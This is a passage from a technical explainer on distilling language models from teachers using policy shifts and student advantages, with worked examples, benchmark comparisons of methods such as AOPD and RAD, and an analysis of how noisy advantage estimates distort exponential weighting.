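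Yu and colleagues also took the 1% of tokens that reinforcement learning had favoured most in 200 maths solutions, and used an automatic classifier to label the part of the solution each belonged to. For this teacher, planning was overrepresented, accounting for 15.7% of these tokens but only 8.6% of all tokens. Carrying out the steps was underrepresented, accounting for 24.0% of these tokens compared with 40.7% of all tokens.

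### Checking the shift against an intermediate checkpoint

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints cannot show whether the teacher changed steadily or reversed course. Hou and colleagues therefore add a checkpoint from the middle of the teacher's training. For each position in the student's text, they compute the teacher's early and late shifts and subtract from each its average under the student's probabilities. They measure agreement between the results by their cosine, weighted by the same probabilities. The cosine is 1 if both shifts point the same way and negative if they largely oppose each other. Their method, Waypoint-OPD, multiplies the full shift by this cosine, or by zero if the cosine is negative.

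Suppose the teacher in the three-token example had probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35 halfway through training. Both halves then favoured token 1 over token 2, so the cosine is 0.99 and nearly the whole shift counts. If the halfway probabilities had instead been 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, the second half would have undone part of the first. The cosine would be negative and the position would contribute nothing, even though the starting and final probabilities are the same in both cases.

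Hou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter teacher for 1,200 steps in each domain and took the intermediate checkpoint at step 600. The figures are average percentages over seven maths benchmarks and five coding tests. The 30-billion-parameter student uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

| Student | Domain | Before | Ordinary distillation | Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD | Teacher |
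|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Maths | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| 14 billion | Maths | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 | 56.1 |
| 30 billion | Maths | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 | 56.1 |
| 8 billion | Code | 41.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 53.3 | 55.4 |
| 14 billion | Code | 47.7 | 51.7 | 56.3 | 57.8 | 55.4 |
| 30 billion | Code | 50.3 | 51.9 | 56.4 | 57.5 | 55.4 |

Direct-OPD beat ordinary distillation in all six comparisons, which is evidence for the policy shift from researchers who did not invent it. Waypoint-OPD added another 1.2 to 2.7 points. For the 8-billion-parameter student in maths, replacing the cosine with 1 everywhere lowered the average from 56.1% to 53.5%, and randomly shuffling the cosines between positions lowered it to 51.2%. The benefit therefore depends on which positions the method suppresses. Checkpoints from steps 500, 600 and 700 all gave about 56.1% or 56.2%,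 so the exact choice hardly mattered.

The comparison may still overstate Waypoint-OPD's advantage. Hou and colleagues allowed replies of up to 16,384 tokens in every run, eight times the length Feng and colleagues used for Direct-OPD. If the shift is unreliable late in long replies, some of Waypoint-OPD's gain may come from suppressing noise that shorter replies would have avoided.

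## Weighting the teacher's actions by what helps the student

Policy-shift methods make the student more likely to choose tokens that reinforcement learning made more likely in the teacher, whether or not the student can do anything useful after choosing them.

The four replies cannot illustrate this problem because each counts as a single action, with nothing left to do after it. In one of their proofs, Sabbaghi and colleagues use a task with two decisions. The model first picks a safe or a difficult route, then succeeds or fails. For one value of their parameter, the probabilities are as follows.

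| Route | Student picks it | Teacher picks it | Success if the student finishes | Success if the teacher finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Difficult | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The teacher succeeds 90% of the time and the student 82%. If the teacher finishes, both routes are worth 0.9 and both have an advantage of zero. If the student finishes, the safe route has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.82 = 0.08 and the difficult one has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.82 = −0.72. If the teacher succeeded slightly more often on the difficult route, its advantages would favour that route, even though the student fails there 90% of the time.

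The choice of advantage also determines what the student learns. Weighting by the teacher's advantage passes on the teacher's preferences, including those that only help a model as capable as the teacher. If the weights come from the student's advantage instead, the student learns whatever raises its own score on a measured task. For example, when the task reward is whether an answer is correct, a teacher's preference for polite wording has a student advantage of about zero, so the student does not learn it.

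### Earlier answers from imitation learning

The AggreVaTe algorithm, from *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), extends DAgger by using the teacher's values. In the first round, an expert performs the task, tries some action at a random moment and then carries on, while the algorithm records the cost that follows. The learner trains to pick actions with low recorded costs. An action after which even the expert would fall off a cliff gets a very high cost, whereas plain imitation treats all departures from the expert alike. The method assumes that, after taking an action, the learner can behave almost as well as the expert.

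*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) interprets AggreVaTe as one approximate step of policy improvement starting from the expert. In each state, the learner looks for the action that would be best if the expert took over afterward. The learner can therefore outperform the expert if it can represent the improved policy.

*Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) covers the case where the expert is imperfect or the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. Judging an action by how well the expert finishes the task afterward then hides errors that compound when the learner acts alone. But a learner that visits only its own states and judges actions only by how well it finishes the task itself learns nothing from the expert. The paper's compromise is to judge actions by the result when a mixture of the two policies finishes the task.

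The advantage can also come from a different model. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) scores a step in a language model's reasoning by the model's own Q plus α times the step's advantage under a separate "prover" policy. The prover should succeed much more often after some of the student's steps than after others, and even a prover weaker than the student can meet this condition. In the two-route task, the teacher would be a useless prover because it succeeds equally often after either step. For a poor student, the paper recommends a prover that makes several attempts with the student's own policy and keeps the best.

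### Student advantages on teacher actions

Sabbaghi and colleagues keep the teacher as the source of suggestions but judge each suggestion by the student's advantage. They call their method Advantage-Based On-Policy Distillation, or AOPD. With S for the student that writes the replies and T for the teacher, it maximises the average over the student's states of

Σ T(a|s) A^S(s,a) log π_θ(a|s)

Without the factor A^S, this would be forward-KL distillation on the student's own text. The factor makes the student more likely to choose teacher actions that improve its chance of success and less likely to choose those that reduce it.

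Suppose the student chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If the student finishes the reply, the reply succeeds half the time after the first token and a quarter of the time after the second. The student's value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, so the tokens' advantages are 0.1 and −0.15. The teacher may well have a good reason to prefer the second token, but this student cannot make use of it.

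To compare single training steps, Sabbaghi and colleagues add a penalty of KL(S‖π)/η, where η is the step size. The penalised objective is again a weighted sum of log-probabilities, so its optimum is proportional to the weights:

forward KL: π(a) ∝ S(a) + η T(a)

AOPD: π(a) ∝ S(a) + η T(a) A^S(a)

| Policy, with η = 0.5 | First token | Second token | Average student advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before the step | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 |
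| After forward-KL imitation | 0.467 | 0.533 | −0.033 |
| After AOPD | 0.642 | 0.358 | +0.011 |

If the student still finishes the reply as before, imitation lowers its success rate from 40% to about 36.7%, while AOPD raises it to about 41.1%.

The theorem gives both changes in general. After an imitation step, the average advantage is η/(1+η) times the teacher's average advantage under the student, which can have either sign. Here it is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.15 = −0.1. After an AOPD step, the average advantage is

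η Σ T(a) A^S(a)² / (1 + η Σ T(a) A^S(a))

The numerator is a sum of squares, so the result cannot be negative in any state. The identity that Peng and colleagues used to compare two policies extends this conclusion to whole replies.

The theorem assumes exact advantages, a student that can represent any policy, and a step small enough to keep all probabilities positive. In the example, η must be below 3.3. Real training meets the first two conditions only approximately.

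AOPD also keeps learning after the student has matched the teacher, whereas forward-KL imitation stops at that point. In the four-reply example, if the student starts as a copy of the teacher, one AOPD step with η = 1 multiplies each reply's probability by one plus that reply's advantage. The probabilities become 0.44, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.05, and the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.606.

### Estimating the objective without extra replies

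Measuring A^S directly would require the student to finish the reply many times after every token the teacher might suggest. Sabbaghi and colleagues avoid this by reusing the replies that the student has already written. For a reply with reward R, the estimate is

(R − b) Σ_t [w_t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) − Σ_a T(a|s_t) log π_θ(a|s_t)]

divided by the number of tokens. The ratio w_t = T(a_t|s_t)/S(a_t|s_t) corrects for the fact that the student chose the token. The baseline b is the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt.

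On average, the first term in the brackets contributes T(a)(Q(a) − b) for each token and the second subtracts T(a)(V − b). The baseline cancels, leaving T(a)A(a). In the two-token example, with b set to zero for simplicity, replies that begin with the first token have an average reward of 0.5 and a ratio of 1/3. They contribute 0.5 × (1/3 − 0.2), about 0.067, to the first token's weight. Replies that begin with the second token contribute 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05 to the same weight. The average under the student's probabilities is 0.6 × 0.067 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, which matches the teacher's probability of 0.2 times the advantage of 0.1.

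After a better-than-average reply, the estimate therefore raises the probability of the student's own tokens, especially those to which the teacher also assigns high probability, and lowers the probability of the teacher's alternatives. After a worse-than-average reply, it does the reverse. If every reply to a prompt earns the same reward, R − b is zero and the student learns nothing from that prompt.

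The ratio can become very large for a token that the student rarely writes. Sabbaghi and colleagues cap it at 4 and, in the second term, limit the teacher's probability to four times the student's. For example, if the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.01, the method uses 0.04 as the teacher's probability. Applying the limit to both terms preserves the guarantee of improvement, and training fluctuated much more without the limit. The limit also reduces the instability that negative weights cause on a fixed record, because the push against a poor token now shrinks along with the student's probability of choosing it. But a good token that the student almost never tries gets little support.

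### Why adding a reward may not be enough

An obvious alternative is to keep ordinary imitation and add the task reward to the objective, with a number λ setting the strength of imitation. For a small step, the change in average reward is then η times the sum, over the states the student visits, of

Σ S(a) A^S(a)² + λ Σ T(a) A^S(a)

The first part comes from the reward and is never negative. The second comes from imitation and does not depend on whether the first is large enough to offset it.

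In the two-route task, the reward part is about 0.148. Imitation contributes −0.64 at the first decision, where it pulls the student towards the difficult route. It contributes only +0.08 at the second, where it teaches the student to finish that route, because the student gets there only one time in ten. The total is 0.148 − 0.56λ, so any λ above about 0.26 makes the student worse at first. If the student has a 1% chance of taking the difficult route, a 1% chance of succeeding on it and a 1% chance of failing on the safe one, with the teacher adjusted in the same way, the threshold falls to about 0.02. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that for every fixed λ there is some task on which the first step lowers the reward, even though the teacher is better than the student.

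A developer can still choose a λ that works on a particular task. The drop in success rate may also be temporary. If both of the student's decisions move towards the teacher's at the same rate, its success rate falls from 82% to about 70%, returns to 82% when the student is seven-eighths of the way to matching the teacher, and ends at 90%. A student that is too small to reach the seven-eighths point, or that stops training before it, is left with a lower success rate than it started with.

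### Results in mathematics, coding and medicine

The main comparison used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher on maths problems. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is reinforcement learning without a teacher. It calculates each reply's advantage by comparing it with other replies to the same prompt. KDRL adds reverse-KL imitation of the teacher to GRPO. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

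| Method | Open-Thoughts | AIME 2024 | AMC | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 56.6 | 14.7 | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 22.3 | 51.4 | 10.6 |
| KDRL | 72.8 | 25.0 | 55.8 | 12.1 |
| Forward-KL distillation | 73.2 | 32.1 | 61.8 | 16.0 |
| Reverse-KL distillation | 72.0 | 32.6 | 61.0 | 14.2 |
| AOPD | 78.4 | 35.0 | 65.1 | 15.8 |

AOPD came first on three of the four tests, and forward-KL distillation was slightly better on HMMT. Plain distillation improved quickly and then levelled off, while AOPD kept improving. KDRL scored about 7 points below plain distillation on AIME, so adding reward to imitation did not help there.

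The coding results were mixed. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, AOPD solved 74.4% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, compared with 71.8% for GRPO. With ten attempts each, GRPO led 87.9% to 86.5%. On MultiPL-E, which tests several programming languages, forward-KL distillation led 33.3% to 32.5%.

In a second set of experiments, the teacher was the student model given extra information, such as the correct solution. The self-distillation column below gives the results of ordinary imitation of that teacher.

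| Student and test | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | AOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 22.3 | 15.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2024 | 27.5 | 30.6 | 41.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MedQA (medicine) | 61.5 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, MedQA (medicine) | 72.7 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiPL-E (coding) | 38.3 | 39.9 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, MultiPL-E (coding) | 55.9 | 55.2 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
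| Qwen2.5 7B, SciKnowEval (biology) | 20.0 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, SciKnowEval (biology) | 36.0 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 |

In the last row, the student scored lower after AOPD than before it. The drop amounts to two answers because the biology test has only 50 questions, and the small test also makes the 12-point lead in the row above less certain. On the Open-Thoughts test, GRPO also beat AOPD for the smallest student, by 71.8% to 70.2%.

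The 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 35.0% on AIME both with a larger teacher and as its own teacher. On Open-Thoughts, it scored 78.4% with the larger teacher and 70.2% as its own. None of these figures comes with a measure of variation between training runs. The methods also used different sampling settings, because AOPD's estimator requires the student to be able to produce every token the teacher might choose.

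### Replacing a single token

Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested the teacher's suggestions without any training. They took 512 of the student's replies, replaced one token in each with the teacher's most probable token, and let the student finish. "Helped" means that a wrong answer became right, and "harmed" means that a right answer became wrong.

| Teacher | Position | Helped | Unchanged | Harmed |
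|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Random | 6.9% | 85.1% | 8.0% |
| Larger model | Greatest disagreement | 9.6% | 80.6% | 9.8% |
| Student with extra information | Random | 8.6% | 83.4% | 8.0% |
| Student with extra information | Greatest disagreement | 9.0% | 81.4% | 9.6% |

Where the larger teacher model disagreed most with the student, the teacher's choice helped in about 49 replies and harmed in about 50. Large disagreement is therefore a poor sign that the student should follow the teacher, yet ordinary distillation pushes the student hardest toward the teacher at those positions.

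The test probably overstates the effect of the tokens. It had no control in which the student kept its own token and finished the reply again, and a second attempt at the same problem can change the answer by chance. A result from a single token is also weak evidence of what happens when the student learns to follow a teacher for a whole paragraph.

### Why another proof favours imitation

A few months earlier, *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proved what looks like the opposite result. Its method, DistIL, trains the student on the student's own text with forward cross-entropy, which differs from the forward KL only by a constant. The paper shows that a small step of size η changes the average reward by ηΔ, where Δ is the teacher's average reward minus the student's. Imitating a better teacher should therefore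 always help.

The proof assumes that the student can represent a small move towards the teacher and that the distribution of states stays fixed. It then treats the entire reply as one action drawn from the teacher. After the step, the student's policy is a mixture in which the teacher writes a small fraction η of the replies from start to finish and the old student writes the rest.

In the two-route task, if the student becomes a mixture of 90% old replies and 10% teacher replies, its success rate rises from 82% to 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 90 = 82.8%. If it moves a tenth of the way towards the teacher at each decision separately, it picks the difficult route 18% of the time, up from 10%, and succeeds on it 18% of the time. Its overall success rate then falls to 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.18, or about 77%.

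Both theorems are correct, and they give the same result whenever a reply is a single decision. The reward of an action then does not depend on which model continues the reply, so the teacher's average advantage under the student equals Δ. The theorems' results differ when the student must continue from a state the teacher's action led to. Language models choose one token at a time, so the AOPD analysis describes an ordinary training step more closely.

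DistIL's actual training objective partly addresses the same concern. Besides imitating the teacher at each token, it makes a token less likely if the student and teacher disagree strongly later in the reply. In the two-route task, they disagree far more after the difficult route than after the safe one. At the first step, this reduces the pull towards the difficult route by about a fifth, but does not reverse it. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the student's reward approaches the teacher's over many rounds if the ratio of their probabilities stays bounded. This is consistent with the calculation in which the student first gets worse and eventually reaches 90%.

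Their paper also warns that the reverse KL, the usual choice for on-policy distillation, can lower the student's reward even when the teacher's is higher. Suppose three replies have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student gives them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, and the teacher with probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, so the average reward is 0.275 for the student and 0.325 for the teacher. A small reverse-KL step mainly reduces the probability of the middle reply, which the student gives nine times as often as the teacher, and part of that probability moves to the third reply. The student's average reward falls, even though neither model has to complete a partial reply, whereas a forward-KL step raises it.

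With an 8-billion-parameter student, DistIL scored 76.1% on science questions, averaged over four subjects, compared with 73.0% for a reverse-KL version of self-distillation. The most informative test used 738 very hard maths problems. GRPO learned nothing from them because the student never found a correct answer, so all its rewards were equal. DistIL's teacher was the same model with the correct solution in its prompt, and imitating it raised a 4-billion-parameter student from 50.3% to 55.3% on AIME 2025. AOPD's estimate would also be zero on such problems. Student advantages can select only among things the student sometimes does successfully, so a student that always fails needs another source of guidance.

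### Letting the advantage limit the teacher's influence

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, start from reinforcement learning and use the teacher only to adjust how far each update can go. Like PPO, GRPO stops pushing on a token once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a set range. Their method, RLAD, replaces the old probability in this ratio with a mixture:

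π_old(a|s)^α × T(a|s)^(1−α)

With α = 1 this is ordinary GRPO, and with α = 0 only the teacher matters. Zhang and colleagues use α = 0.5, which gives the geometric mean. In their logic experiments, they use a range of 0.8 to 1.28.

Suppose the student gave a probability of 0.10 to the token it just wrote. If the teacher's probability is 0.20, the mixture is 0.141, and if it is 0.05, the mixture is 0.071. Training stops pushing the token's probability further when it reaches 0.8 or 1.28 times the mixture.

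| | GRPO | RLAD, teacher at 0.20 | RLAD, teacher at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token in a good reply rises to | 0.128 | 0.181 | no rise |
| Token in a poor reply falls to | 0.080 | no fall | 0.057 |

In RLAD, the reward determines whether a token's probability rises or falls, and the teacher determines how far it can move, if at all. When the advantage is zero, the teacher has no influence. RLAD also adjusts only tokens that the student wrote, whereas AOPD can make the teacher's alternatives more likely after a failed reply.

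An 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.6-billion-parameter student were used to compare methods on a set of logic puzzles. The student scored 94% with RLAD, 92% with KDRL and 76% with GRPO. On the hardest puzzles, the scores were 83%, 75% and 63%. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, the average over nine maths scores was 66.5 for RLAD, 64.9 for KDRL and 61.0 for GRPO. Running the teacher increased the time for each batch by about 16%.

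Zhang and colleagues also tried a teacher smaller than the student. On the logic puzzles, the student scored 95.0% with GRPO alone, 94.6% with RLAD and 91.0% with KDRL. RLAD thus protects a student from a weak teacher, but it did not improve the student in this test. Direct-OPD did improve students that were already ahead of their teachers.

The comparisons leave out plain on-policy distillation, which beat KDRL in the maths experiments of Sabbaghi and colleagues, so a lead over KDRL is weaker evidence than it appears.

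### Predicting the effect of each token's update

*Reward-Aligned Distillation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison and proposes another way to decide when to follow the teacher. AOPD's criterion is whether a teacher's token would help the student in the current reply, but learning one token also changes the student's behaviour on other prompts. The paper's method, RAD, therefore estimates whether imitating the teacher at a given token would raise the student's reward across a batch of prompts.

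Each iteration has five steps:

1. The student writes replies, and the teacher scores every token.
2. A copy of the student takes a temporary training step, using the same starting weight c for all tokens.
3. This temporary student answers a separate set of prompts. Their rewards provide an estimate of p, the direction in which to change the parameters to increase the reward.
4. Each token gets a score that is positive if imitating the teacher at that token moves the parameters along p, and negative if it moves them the other way.
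5. The scores adjust the weights, limited to between c − 1 and c + 1. The method discards the temporary student, and the original one takes a real step with the new weights.

In the main experiments c is zero, so the weights range from −1 to 1. If g_t is the gradient of the imitation loss at token t, the token's weight before the limit is applied is proportional to the negative inner product −⟨g_t, p⟩. A plain gradient step is then a positive multiple of Σ⟨g_t, p⟩g_t. Its inner product with p is a sum of squares, as in the AOPD theorem, so every token contributes to a predicted increase in reward.

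The teacher's preference at each token sets the direction along which the student can move, and the reward determines whether the student moves toward that preference or, if the weight is negative, away from it.

Chen and colleagues compared methods after each method had generated the same number of training replies. The maths figures are averages over six competition benchmarks, and the coding figures come from LiveCodeBench. The teachers had about 30 billion parameters.

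| Method | Maths, Qwen3 1.7B | Maths, Qwen3 4B | Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | Coding, OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 13.4 | 52.4 | 24.9 | 43.9 |
| GRPO | 24.5 | 57.3 | 29.9 | 52.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 31.1 | 53.1 | 43.4 | 44.9 |
| RLAD | 30.2 | 50.9 | 46.0 | 50.9 |
| RAD | 39.1 | 59.8 | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| Teacher | 65.2 | 65.2 | 63.3 | 60.2 |

RAD was best in all four columns. RLAD did worse than plain distillation on maths and left the 4-billion-parameter student below its starting point. On coding, it beat plain distillation with both students and was the strongest existing method for the smaller student. RLAD's usefulness seems to depend heavily on the task and the student.

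RAD can take considerably more computation than plain distillation. On maths, it took 16.7 hours compared with 14.3 for the smaller student, and 26.8 hours compared with 12.5 for the larger one. A simpler version omits the temporary student and reuses the original replies to estimate p. It needed twice as many updates and reached similar averages of 38.4% and 60.8%.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the weights mattered by altering them. On four of the maths benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 32.7% with RAD after 100 updates. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each reply lowered the score to 6.4%, and reversing the scores lowered it to 0.4%. Allowing only positive weights lowered it to 25.0%, so a good part of the gain came from moving the student away from the teacher at some tokens.

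By contrast, Xiao and colleagues lost only about a point when they shuffled the sizes of ordinary distillation signals. They kept each signal's sign, whereas shuffling RAD's weights also reassigns the signs.

The evidence on why RAD works is less clear. At the start of training, ordinary distillation moved the parameters slightly against the estimated direction p, with a cosine of −0.14, and the new weights raised the cosine to 0.45. After 100 updates the two cosines were 0.00 and 0.02, so the reweighted update was almost unrelated to p. Measuring p before rather than after the temporary step raised the smaller student's score to 34.3% but lowered the larger student's from 55.3% to 47.2%.

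Chen and colleagues also applied RAD to OPD², which, like Direct-OPD, compares a teacher with the base model it came from. The added weights raised the average on the same four benchmarks from 28.3% to 31.0% for the smaller student and from 53.1% to 59.6% for the larger one, almost equal to the teacher's 59.8%. A developer with both a pair of teacher checkpoints and a measurable reward can therefore use the checkpoints to identify the preferences the teacher acquired, and the reward to decide which of them the student should adopt.

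## Noise in the advantage estimates

The running example gives the exact advantage of each reply. In practice, a developer has to estimate it, and two estimates for the same reply can differ. Exponential weights magnify these differences, and an overestimate changes the weight more than an underestimate of the same size. The errors considered here would average out over enough measurements, unlike errors that favour the same behaviour every time.

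### Where the noise comes from

One source of noise is having too few samples. If a developer estimates a token's Q from K completions and each has a 50% chance of success, the standard error is 0.5/√K, which is 0.5 for one completion, 0.125 for 16 and 0.05 for 100. Many tokens in a long reply change the chance of success by less than 0.05, so even with 100 completions the standard error is larger than their effect.

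A value network can replace these samples, but it also makes errors. An error in the baseline for a prompt leaves the relative weights of that prompt's replies unchanged, but shifts their weight relative to replies to other prompts. At the β of 0.05 that Peng and colleagues use, a baseline that is 0.1 too low multiplies the weight of every reply to that prompt by 7.4.

If the network also estimates the value after each action, its errors differ between actions and no longer cancel. This is worse in long tasks because the errors need not shrink in proportion to the value gap between good and bad actions. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) point out in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that this gap shrinks exponentially with the distance to the goal. For example, if reaching the goal earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an action that saves one step is worth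 about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away and 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away.

Randomness in the environment adds noise to the advantage estimates even when the value network is perfect. Zhou and colleagues estimate an action's advantage as the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. They acknowledge that this estimate is too optimistic in random environments, because it attributes whatever happened next to the action.

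Finally, the reward itself can vary. A language model acting as a judge may give the same reply different scores. A program that checks answers is consistent, but it may reject a correct answer because of its format. Across many prompts, such mistakes can resemble random noise.

### How exponentiation changes the noise

Suppose the estimated advantage is the true one plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An overestimate of size β multiplies the weight by 2.72, and an underestimate of the same size multiplies it by 0.37. The average of these two factors is 1.54, not 1. Over the whole normal distribution, the average factor is

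exp(σ²/2β²)

If σ is the same for every reply, this factor cancels. Otherwise, the replies with the noisiest estimates gain weight. For example, if two replies are equally good but one is measured exactly and the other has σ = β, the noisy one gets 62% of their combined weight.

Noise also makes the student depend on fewer examples. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally reliable average. For equally good replies with the same σ, the effective sample size is exp(−σ²/β²) times the number of examples in the record.

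| σ/β | Average weight multiplied by | Noisy reply's share against an exact one | Effective share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 53% | 78% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 62% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 3.08 | 75% | 11% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 2% |

At σ = 2β, a record of 1,000 replies is worth about 18.

Both effects depend on the ratio σ/β, so a lower temperature requires more accurate estimates. With a success rate of one half, reducing σ to 0.1 takes 25 completions, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 100. Halving β therefore quadruples the number of completions needed to keep the same effective share.

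In the running example, suppose a judge scores replies A, C and D exactly, but its scores for B have noise of σ = 0.5. It scores each of the 300 copies of B separately, and the table uses the resulting average weights.

| β | B's probability, exact scores | B's probability, noisy scores | Average reward, exact scores | Average reward, noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
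| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

Lowering the temperature β always helps when the scores are exact, but when they are noisy, the average reward peaks at a β of about 0.27. At 0.15, the student does worse than a plain copy of the teacher, which earns 0.5. In an actual record of 300 copies, the outcome at the lowest temperature would depend mostly on a few very high scores.

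### Why lucky outcomes gain weight

The same arithmetic explains the counterexample of Štrupl and colleagues, in which exponential weighting gave a gamble more weight than a better safe action. Suppose one action always earns 0.55, while another earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. At β = 0.25, the safe action's weight is exp(2.2), about 9, and the gamble's average weight is (exp(4) + 1)/2, about 28. The gamble gets about three times the weight although it earns less on average. Subtracting a baseline does not help here either.

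At this temperature, the gamble gets as much weight as a guaranteed reward of 0.83. The two actions get equal weight only when β is about 2.5. At that value, a perfect reply gets just 1.5 times the weight of a worthless one, so the method is close to plain imitation.

Filtering can have the same problem. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a safe action earns 0.6 and a coin flip earns 1 or 0. A filter that keeps only returns above 0.8 keeps only the winning flips. Each of these earned 1, but a student that imitates them always flips the coin and earns 0.5 on average.

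The bias does not change the order of actions if every reward is 0 or 1. An action that succeeds with probability p then has an average weight proportional to

1 + p (exp(1/β) − 1)

which always rises with p. A checker that marks answers only right or wrong therefore avoids the problem, while partial credit or a judge's graded score can bring it back.

### Signed weights and random mistakes

Signed weights do not have this bias, because noisy estimates of an advantage average to its true value. The noise still matters when there are few examples. Reply A has an advantage of 0.1, so with σ = 0.5 a single estimate has the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging over 400 independently scored copies reduces the standard error to 0.025, so the sign of the average is almost certainly right.

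If the record contains only one copy of A and its estimated advantage has the wrong sign, training suppresses a good reply, and on a fixed record nothing limits how far A's probability can fall. With exponential weights and β = 0.5, the same underestimate of 0.5 lowers A's weight from 1.22 to 0.45, so training still imitates A, but less strongly.

A checker's mistakes can be described by two rates. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong replies that it accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct replies that it rejects. If the mistakes are random, a wrong reply earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The gap between them, which would be 1 with a perfect checker, is

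J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Signed advantages shrink by this factor. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, over repeated training, wrong replies die out if J is positive, nothing is learned on average if J is zero, and wrong replies take over if J is negative. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors confirmed the boundary at zero.

Noise affects positive weights differently. As the temperature β approaches zero, only accepted replies keep any weight, so the average weight of a correct reply is at most (1 − ρ⁻)/ρ⁺ times that of a wrong one. With 10% errors of each kind, this limit is 9. At β = 0.5, the ratio is 4.1, compared with 7.4 for a perfect checker.

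*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such mistakes. The table applies both formulas to three of the checkers covered in the survey, treating the errors as random.

| Checker | Wrong replies accepted | Correct replies rejected | Factor on signed weights (J) | Largest ratio for positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based maths checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | no limit |
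| Language model as maths checker | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| AceMath-7B, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 30 |

The last two checkers look similar for signed weights, but for positive weights the reward model separates right answers from wrong ones far better. A strict checker is therefore a better choice than a lenient one for exponential or filtered weights. The reward model's figures come from a test with artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to recognise than a model's natural mistakes.

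### Reducing the noise

The most direct remedy is to average several estimates before taking the exponential. In the inconsistent-judge example at β = 0.15, averaging four scores for each copy of B halves σ and raises the average reward from 0.48 to 0.93, close to the 0.95 that exact scores give. Averaging four separately computed weights instead would leave the bias unchanged.

This requires four times as many scores, and the extra scores help only if their errors are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading language models carried about as much information as two independent votes. Averaging two independent scores reduces σ by a factor of 1.4, whereas averaging nine would reduce it by a factor of 3.

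Capping the weights adds almost no computation. In the same example, a cap of 20 lowers the average weight of B from 35 to 2.5 and raises the student's average reward from 0.48 to 0.83. With exact scores, the cap would have lowered the reward from 0.95 to 0.93. The disadvantage is that all advantages large enough to reach the cap get the same weight, which with the settings of Peng and colleagues means every advantage above 0.15.

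In long tasks, TD(λ) removes some of the noise caused by luck after an action. It combines several estimates of the return, each of which adds the recorded rewards for n steps to the value network's prediction for the rest. The n-step estimate gets a weight proportional to λ^(n−1), so Peng and colleagues look ahead 20 steps on average with λ set to 0.95. In their experiments, using the complete recorded return gave somewhat worse results but was still competitive on some tasks. TD(λ) reduces noise in the return but introduces errors from the value network. Using it with a language model would require a value network that can evaluate unfinished replies.

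Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of their group, as GRPO does, makes it possible to use one temperature for all prompts, but it can magnify noise. Suppose eight replies are equally good and a judge's scores vary by only 0.01. The division turns this variation into noise with a standard deviation of 1. A checker's errors can also be magnified. If all eight replies to a hard problem are wrong, a checker that accepts 10% of wrong replies will accept at least one of them in 57% of such groups. If it accepts only one, that reply gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct reply among eight would get.

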